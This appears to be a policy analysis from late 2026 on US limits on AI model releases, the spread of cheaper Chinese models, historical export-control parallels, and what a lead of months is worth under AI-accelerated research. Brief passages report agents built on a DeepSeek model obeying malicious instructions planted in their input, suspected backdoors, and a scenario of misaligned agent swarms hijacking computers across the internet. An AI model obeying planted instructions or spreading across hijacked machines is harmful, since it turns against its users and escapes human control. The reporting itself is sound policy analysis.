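Foreign customers may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap or good enough, because they can run it privately, or because no American official can switch it off. Only the last reason concerns restrictions. Restrictions don't cause the loss of a customer who leaves over price, and ending them won't bring that customer back.

The fastest known shift to Chinese models came when Washington was not limiting American releases. In the RAND report *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) used estimates of website traffic in 135 countries to compare seven American chatbot services with 13 Chinese ones. Monthly visits to the Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 in January, and their share of all visits rose from 3 to 13 percent.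 Many of the new visits were probably additional use rather than customers switching, because American services kept growing.

Wang and Siler-Evans doubted that price explained the jump. Chinese developers charged a sixth to a quarter of American prices, but about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Language support and embassies' promotion of AI didn't explain it either. They concluded that R1 was the first Chinese model to come close enough to the American ones for people to consider it.

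Cost may still have mattered to people who paid nothing, because most American companies limited free use (Claude allowed ten questions every five hours). Chinese services gained most in poorer countries, where fewer people can afford a subscription. They also gained a lot in Russia, where many people were already cut off because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there.

Developers who build products on a model do see the price. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 percent of customers, a 1 or 2 percent difference in ability isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His percentages are guesses, but his reasoning fits how developers behave, since they give most routine work to cheap models.

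Demand for privacy is also growing. Accounts that forbid suppliers to keep their data made up 22 percent of spending on OpenRouter in its latest annual figures, up from 9 percent a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr. Fifty companies serve DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter, so customers can use it without sending any data to DeepSeek.

Fear of a cutoff should mainly affect what governments and large institutions do. Gordon reported that organizations in about 15 countries had access to Mythos before the June order. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint expected the order to help Chinese open models, but also expected ambitious countries, such as those in the Middle East, to build their own. Relying on Chinese services also carries a risk of US restrictions. In July 2026 Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury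 Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A customer who fears a cutoff therefore has good reason to download weights or support a domestic developer, but little reason to rent a model from a Chinese company.

### Adoption before and after June 2026

Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order. By November 22, they had led for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The streak therefore began at the start of May, just after DeepSeek released V4 and six weeks before Commerce acted.

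OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of tokens handled by open-weight models at the start and end of the year. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz published a figure for early June, ten days before the order. The table also includes ifanr's figures for spending on programming.

| **Measure on OpenRouter** | **Before the order** | **After the order** |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' share of tokens | 31% (December 2025), 69% (early June 2026) | 78% (late November 2026) |
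| Share of programming spending: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | 4% (November 2025) | 34% (November 2026) |
| Share of programming spending: Anthropic | 76% (January 2026) | 39% (November 2026) |

About four fifths of the shift in tokens came before the order. Tunguz counted only the models named in OpenRouter's rankings, so the June figure isn't exactly comparable with the others, but the difference would have to be very large to reverse that finding. Models from seven Chinese developers produced 87 percent of the open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the period, or roughly two thirds of all tokens.

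The change in programming spending is worse news for Anthropic, because these customers pay for difficult work. The figures don't show when in the year they moved. Between January and November, Chinese developers released DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, any of which could have won customers even without US restrictions. Anthropic also lost share while the market was growing, with paid spending on OpenRouter rising 8.4-fold between early January and late November. If programming spending grew at the same rate, Anthropic earned about four times as much from it in November as in January.

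Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter across all kinds of work. Its customers include many American companies, so none of these figures measures adoption abroad.

Consumers have moved much less than developers. DeepSeek had 3.3 percent of worldwide visits to AI chatbots in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war*. ChatGPT's share fell from 86.6 to 64.6 percent over the previous year, but most of that loss went to Google's Gemini, which reached 22 percent. By June 2025, people had downloaded the DeepSeek app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Gemini apps combined.

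China does better on other measures. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) cites an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the share rose to about 15 percent from about 1 percent a year earlier. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of open models, which people can run or modify themselves, and American developers for about 16 percent.

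Surveys and payment records such as Ramp's provide more information about companies, but the best of them cover the United States. A survey of foreign companies on whether they had switched, and why, would be better evidence on Ng's argument than any count of tokens.

### What a finished task costs

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per finished task. That cost is the price per token times the number of tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The customer also has to pay people to check the work.

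List prices are a poor guide to the first of these quantities. An agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step, and suppliers charge much less for text they have cached (stored temporarily) since the previous step. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. The share of agents' input that came from the cache rose from 55 to 91 percent in a year.

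The average price of a paid token fell by 84 percent between January and late November 2026. OpenRouter estimates, according to ifanr, that cheaper new models accounted for only 3 points of that fall. It attributes the rest to better caching, customers moving to open-weight models, and input making up a growing share of agents' traffic.

With caching included, customers paid about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an October version of that model, and $0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5, nearly 30 times as much. An agent's conversation on OpenRouter averages 112 turns, and the average request carries 86,200 tokens. If each turn is one request, the conversation takes about 9.7 million tokens and costs $5.70 with Opus or $0.19 with DeepSeek.

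Suppose DeepSeek's model needs 2.6 times as many tokens for the same job (the ratio between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in one comparison) and succeeds only half as often. A finished task then costs about a dollar, still less than a fifth of the price with Opus. But the customer saves less than five dollars, which is less than the cost of a $60-an-hour engineer spending five minutes finding and fixing a mistake.

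Cheap models therefore make most sense for work that a program can check or where mistakes do little harm, and expensive ones for work where a person would otherwise have to step in. Software developers on OpenRouter seem to divide their work this way. In October and November, DeepSeek's model handled 33 percent of the tokens they used to write software. Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 percent of the tokens but accounted for 27 percent of the spending. At the average prices above, DeepSeek's model would have accounted for about 9 percent of the spending.

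The price advantage also depends on which American model a customer would otherwise use. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't always cheaper than the small GPT-5.4 mini.

This division of work limits how many customers a release restriction can drive away. The models officials have held back are the most capable and expensive ones. Their customers are paying for ability they can't get elsewhere, so they have a strong reason to return when the model becomes available again. Customers with simpler work were already moving to cheaper models.

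### What holds Chinese models back

Several governments restricted DeepSeek soon after R1 made it famous. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred its products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. Officials worried mostly about personal data stored in China, where the state can demand access to it.

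Running the weights on one's own computers removes that worry but leaves others. CAISI reported in its 2025 evaluation that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. That is a risk for any company that lets an agent read outside email, wherever the model runs. CAISI has a stake in the comparison, but Chinese writers also see trust as a problem. Wang and Siler-Evans cite an analysis by Liu Dan that names suspected backdoors and data leaks as the main obstacles to promoting Chinese models abroad.

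Political alignment also seems to matter. The Chinese services' share of web traffic rose in all 135 countries in 2025, but it generally rose least in Europe and among America's partners in Asia and the Pacific. It went from 0.4 to 4.4 percent in the United States and from 5 to 35 percent in Yemen.

Censorship has hurt the competitiveness of Chinese models less than many observers expected in 2023, when the Chinese search company Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* makes this case. Developers who use a model to fix code, for example, seldom need it to discuss Chinese politics.

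Weaker performance keeps Chinese developers out of much of the best-paid work, but their models can still attract heavy use. Of the ten models that ranked highest on Artificial Analysis's index, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had more than 1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November. Yicai Global concluded that Chinese developers still struggle to turn their lead in traffic into income.

### How long customers stay

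DeepSeek's R1 provides a natural test of whether customers who try a Chinese model keep using it. By August 2025, the Chinese services' share of web visits had fallen from 13 percent to about 6 percent. They were receiving about 500 million visits a month, a third fewer than in February but still more than three times as many as before R1. R1 therefore had a lasting effect, but the Chinese services lost well over half of their gain in share within six months. American companies won it back by releasing better models and features, without any change in policy.

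Software developers leave even faster. Tunguz (2025) found in OpenRouter's data that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40 to 50 percent, while DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept 25 to 35 percent. Some of the users who left must have moved to a newer model from the same company, so AI companies keep a larger share of their customers than their individual models do.

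The turnover hasn't slowed since. In November 2026, 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models less than three months old. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens rose from 17 percent in March, when MiniMax overtook it, to 65 percent in November. Meta's Llama models once had a third of this traffic and now have less than 0.1 percent. In the first week of December, DeepSeek's leading model lost 28 percent of its tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

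American developers take customers from one another just as quickly. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Anthropic's share of the market on OpenRouter reached 68 percent in June, the month of the order, and fell to about 40 percent in September after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic evidently lost far more share to a competitor's new model than to the government's order. Its share recovered to 52 percent with Opus 5.5. In November Google went from 19 to 34 percent in two weeks with Gemini 4 Neon.

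Switching is likely to get even easier. Asplund found that software for choosing among models had become a standard feature of coding tools, data platforms and web hosting. A company that uses it can replace a model by changing a setting, and can switch back the same way.

Customers are more loyal to the tools built around a model. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that many companies moved to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By the summer their costs had surged, but the tool's dominance was "proving hard to shake". If a restriction led such a company to rebuild its working methods around a Chinese or European tool, the same loyalty would delay its return. A restriction of eighteen days is hardly long enough to cause that kind of rebuilding, but one lasting a year might be.

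### Satellites under arms-export rules

People who expect lasting losses from restrictions often point to commercial satellites. During the 1990s, the US government moved communications satellites from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of civilian goods. Congress then investigated whether two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while studying failed launches. It ordered the satellites back onto the weapons list. From March 15, 1999, the satellites and most of their parts fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even when the buyer was British or Japanese.

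American manufacturers then lost much of the market. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put their average share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. The Aerospace Industries Association counted only exports and found that their share fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The association represents American manufacturers, who wanted Congress to relax the rules.

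European companies treated the restriction as an opportunity. Alcatel's satellite business, now part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts so that customers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007, and Indonesian and European operators later bought "ITAR-free" satellites too. But the company gave up the product in 2013, after it emerged that ITAR had covered some of the American suppliers' parts all along.

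The share of the loss that the rules caused is still in dispute. The telecoms crash of 2001 cut demand everywhere. Customers order only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can shift market shares a lot. European manufacturers had been improving before 1999, with government support. Boeing, which bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, had trouble with the solar panels on its new model. Space Systems/Loral won many large orders later in the decade, while the rules were still in force. The ITAR-free satellites are the best evidence of a direct effect, since nobody would have designed them otherwise, but they were a small part of the market.

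Congress let the president relax the export rules in 2013, and most communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list the next year, though they still couldn't be sold to China. The restriction had lasted 15 years by then, and European manufacturers remained in the market afterward.

This precedent suggests that AI restrictions on allies can create competitors that outlast the restrictions, though it fits chips better than models. A satellite operator waits two or three years for delivery and then uses the satellite for about 15 years, so a lost sale stays lost for a long time. A data center full of Huawei processors is a similar but shorter commitment. Models are easier to switch, and a customer who moved from Fable to GLM-5.2 in June could go back in July.

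### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is a closer parallel to AI models, because it is also software that people can copy and send anywhere. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market programs only if their encryption keys were at most 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days with borrowed computers.

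The government relaxed the limits in steps. At the end of 1996, it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit keys if companies promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. Few customers wanted products with this feature. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 new rules let companies sell ordinary products with keys of any length in most countries after a one-time review.

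Officials had several reasons to relax the export limits. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and software companies lobbied hard. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Foreign products also made the limits look pointless. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, many of them as strong as the ones Americans couldn't export.

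American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems after 2000, although industry groups had predicted losses of tens of billions of dollars. Most foreign customers had kept using American software and either put up with its weak encryption or added a foreign encryption product.

South Korea did develop a lasting substitute. Its information security agency created a cipher called SEED in the late 1990s, because the 40-bit keys allowed under the American limits were too weak for banking. Foreign browsers didn't support SEED, so Korean banks required customers to install an add-on for Microsoft's Internet Explorer. As a side effect, many Koreans needed an American company's browser for online banking well into the 2010s, long after the limits had gone.

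A government could now have a similar effect by requiring its banks and ministries to use a domestic AI model. Procurement rules are much harder to reverse than a developer's choice of model. South Korea is already sponsoring Korean-language models, and Sung Kim, founder of the Korean developer Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" a few days after the June order.

The comparison with encryption fails in one respect, which is that frontier models are harder to make. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a few good programmers could write a product as secure as any American one, while building a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. Foreign alternatives to the best American models are therefore fewer and usually somewhat worse, which gives customers more reason to come back.

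### What earlier controls cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures what happens to American companies when the US government restricts their customers. It covers every Chinese organization added to three Commerce Department lists, including the Entity List, and uses a database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers. It compares these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but not to listed customers. Most comparisons run from three years before a listing to three years after.

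In the 20 trading days after an announcement, the affected suppliers' shares lost 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. That comes to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 in the sample. In the years that followed, their revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Their investment didn't fall significantly, which somewhat eases the concern that lost sales mean less innovation.

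After three years, the suppliers had not replaced the customers they lost. Their number of American customers stayed about the same, and they gained no significant share of customers in allied countries. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, even though the law allowed these relationships. They probably did so because they feared that these customers would pass the goods on.

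The listed Chinese companies coped better. They found new suppliers in China, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, though that number doesn't show whether the replacements were as good or as cheap. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, for example, kept selling to listed companies for years before its own government restricted it.

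The revenue and employment estimates leave out 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer hurt the supplier's share price more than the first one. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but less precise results with those cases included. The $130 billion is a loss of market value, which depends on what investors expected, and not revenue that the suppliers lost.

The study directly examines the same kind of policy as the chip restrictions, and it supports Jensen Huang's claim that Chinese customers will find other suppliers. Its financial data end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips. Nvidia has since easily found other buyers, so the study probably overstates what a blocked sale to China costs the company today. The study also didn't examine what happens when Washington lifts a restriction. China's hesitation over the H200 suggests that winning customers back can be difficult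 even when they want the product.

The findings apply less well to AI models. A company that makes a part for one Chinese factory may need years to find another buyer for it, but a model developer can sell the same service to other customers. When computing power is scarce, it can give a lost customer's capacity to one who is waiting. The finding that suppliers also dropped customers who weren't on any list may be more relevant. Anthropic likewise shut Fable off for Americans, whom the June order didn't cover. An American company can therefore lose many more customers under a narrow order than officials meant to exclude, at least while the order lasts.

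## What a lead of months is worth

Huang and Amodei disagree about what a lead of a few months is worth, so they could want different policies even if they agreed on every figure about chips, customers and lag. The value of such a lead depends mostly on whether AI-driven research would let the leader get too far ahead to catch in that time. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal, but faster progress does not by itself make a lead last longer.

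### A worked example

Suppose two developers each improve their models by one unit a month, and one is six months behind the other. The leader then builds a model that can do much of the leader's research, which doubles its pace to two units a month. Six months later the rival builds such a model, and its pace doubles too.

During those six months the leader gains 12 units and the rival gains 6, so the gap in ability doubles from 6 units to 12. It then stays at 12 because both are moving equally fast. But the rival now covers 12 units in six months, so it is still six months behind.

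The table shows this case and three variations, nine months after the leader crosses the threshold.

| **What happens** | **Gap in units** | **Lag in months** |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's pace doubles once | 12 | 6 |
| Each developer's pace doubles again after every 12 units | 18 | 6 |
| The leader's method leaks after two months | 8 | 4 |
| The rival's pace rises by only half | 13.5 | 6.75, and growing |

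If the pace doubles after every 12 units of progress, the leader needs six months for its first 12 units, three for the next 12 and one and a half for the 12 after that. It is then 27 units ahead, although the rival would still reach every level six months later. Mathematically, the leader's progress becomes infinite after 12 months, just as the rival finishes its first 12 units. Real progress would hit a limit before then, such as the supply of chips. But this is the situation in which a small lead could be decisive, because nearly all the progress happens within six months. Even then, the leader would have to use its advantage before the rival reached the same level.

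Leaks shorten the lag. If the rival learns the method after two months, through theft, imitation or a researcher who changes jobs, it speeds up four months early and the lag falls to four months. If the leader sells the model that does the research, the rival could speed up immediately, and the lag would fall to three months. Limits on US releases would therefore protect the lead more during automated research than they do now, provided they stopped rivals from using the model as well as copying it.

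Supporters of chip controls hope for the outcome in the last row, where the rival falls further behind in months as well as units.

The pace of AI progress has already nearly doubled once. It rose by about 90 percent in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Chinese developers learned the new methods and ended up fewer months behind than before. This suggests that a faster pace doesn't necessarily produce a longer lead. It may be a poor guide to automated research, though, because copying a training method takes fewer chips than running a large number of AI systems as researchers.

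### How much faster research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

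The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. A general acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included.

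METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

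Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason and shows that it takes such leaks seriously. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had earlier played down the acceleration, even though a dramatic finding might seem to serve its interests. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rapid pace could attract investors. The finding also supports Amodei's argument for slowing down. Yet in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its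 private estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

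Google reached a different conclusion about its own work in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

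On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both he and the October safety report could be right, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could do a lot of useful work while only keeping overall progress on its usual trend. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a company that had just released several models, whereas the safety report's task was to compare progress with a trend.

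So the evidence of a large speed-up is good for one American company and weaker for the others. None of these measurements covers a Chinese developer.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

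1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widened this to two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work from the same chips.
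3. Researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about 12 times. Cotra wrote that if AI makes researchers even faster as it improves, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* also mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

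The square root in Cotra's estimate implies that a developer with the same amount of research work but a sixth of the chips for experiments would discover better methods about 41 percent as fast. Once AI does most of the work, a shortage of chips also reduces the amount of work, so chip controls would slow the developer even more. Yet Chinese developers have roughly kept pace with far fewer chips. Either copying makes up for much of the shortage, or this simple formula exaggerates its effect. A developer that is behind also has easier discoveries left to make.

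Others doubt that faster work leads so readily to faster progress. Thomas Kwa and commenters on his post consider what happens when AI speeds up only programming, though Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree with him. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be shortened, even instant programming would at most double the researcher's output. A company might test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

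The evidence therefore justifies taking a compounding lead seriously, but not expecting one. A doubling over one year is consistent with both the first and second rows of the table. Telling them apart would require another doubling, without a similar one in China soon afterward.

### Military and cyber advantage

A new AI model can strengthen cyberattacks as soon as it is ready, but better weapons take time to build. A lead of months is therefore worth more in cyberspace than on a battlefield.

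In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing an accident, but if abilities do grow that quickly, a government six months ahead could have a weapon that its rival had no equivalent to.

A lead of months would be a temporary advantage unless the leader used it to slow the rival down, for example by sabotaging the rival's data centers. Such sabotage would be an act of aggression against a nuclear power. A leader can use the time more safely for defense, by repairing flaws in its own software before the rival's models can find them.

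### Commercial advantage

A company with the best model can charge more for it and spend the revenue on chips for the next one. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

Revenue that grows eightfold a year nearly triples in six months. A company on the same path but six months behind would earn a little over a third as much at any moment, and would have correspondingly less to spend on compute. A short lead can grow this way even without any AI doing research.

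But a company six months behind may not follow the same path. Chinese developers charge far less, and customers switch within weeks to better or cheaper models. The leader earns a premium while it is ahead and has to win it again with each release. A national lead also matters less if Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than being ahead. So the leader's most durable commercial benefit is probably the chips and data centers it buys with its revenue.

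### Time for safety work

The leader can also use its lead to make AI safer. Amodei wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because researchers had little to study when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

If the rival keeps up its pace, the leader can delay its models by no more than the length of its lead without falling behind, however it spreads out the slowdown. In late 2026 that lead was roughly two to five months, much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

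The same limit applies if the leader refuses to let AI speed up its research. In the worked example, a leader that stayed at its old pace would keep its whole lead for the first six months. The rival would then double its pace and catch up after another six months. The leader could have reached that level six months sooner by using AI.

The allowance grows if the rival slows down too. Let L be the lead in months, and let d be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying the leader and slows in step with it. The leader can then delay its models by L/(1 − d) months before the rival draws level:

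| **Share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader** | **Delay that a four-month lead permits** |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months |
| Two thirds | 12 months |
| Five sixths | 24 months |

Nobody has a good measure of this share for Chinese developers. Chip controls or an agreement could also slow them down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give American companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the US lead. Coordination among American companies can preserve their positions relative to one another, but it can preserve the lead over China only if Chinese developers also slow down.

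A single company has even less room, because its closest competitors are usually other American companies. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also thought a company has more influence on how others behave when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. Some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and he expected them to need government support.

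### The proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI's leaders also want developers to slow down together. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

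The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. The model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The average of −ln p over many tokens is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

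Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not train models below an agreed loss until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. This limit has an advantage over a limit on compute because it also covers a company that trains a better model with the same chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that companies under a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code,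 so nobody can compare the results directly.

OpenAI's history supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved with reasoning models in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each one's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore cut the pace to about 52 percent at best, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov wasn't sure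 that the result applies to closed models, or to companies that a limit forced to rely on reinforcement learning. He also pointed out that a company could make its perplexity look worse on purpose, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, but an American agreement would eventually have to deal with China. If it halved the pace of American progress and Chinese developers kept their current pace, they would make up a four-month lag in eight months. Including Chinese developers would require a way to check their results, and OpenAI's two essays don't provide for outside checks even on American companies. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside each company. That would be easier to arrange at American companies than at Chinese ones, where the evaluators would need access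 to some of China's most valuable models and the secret code used to test them.
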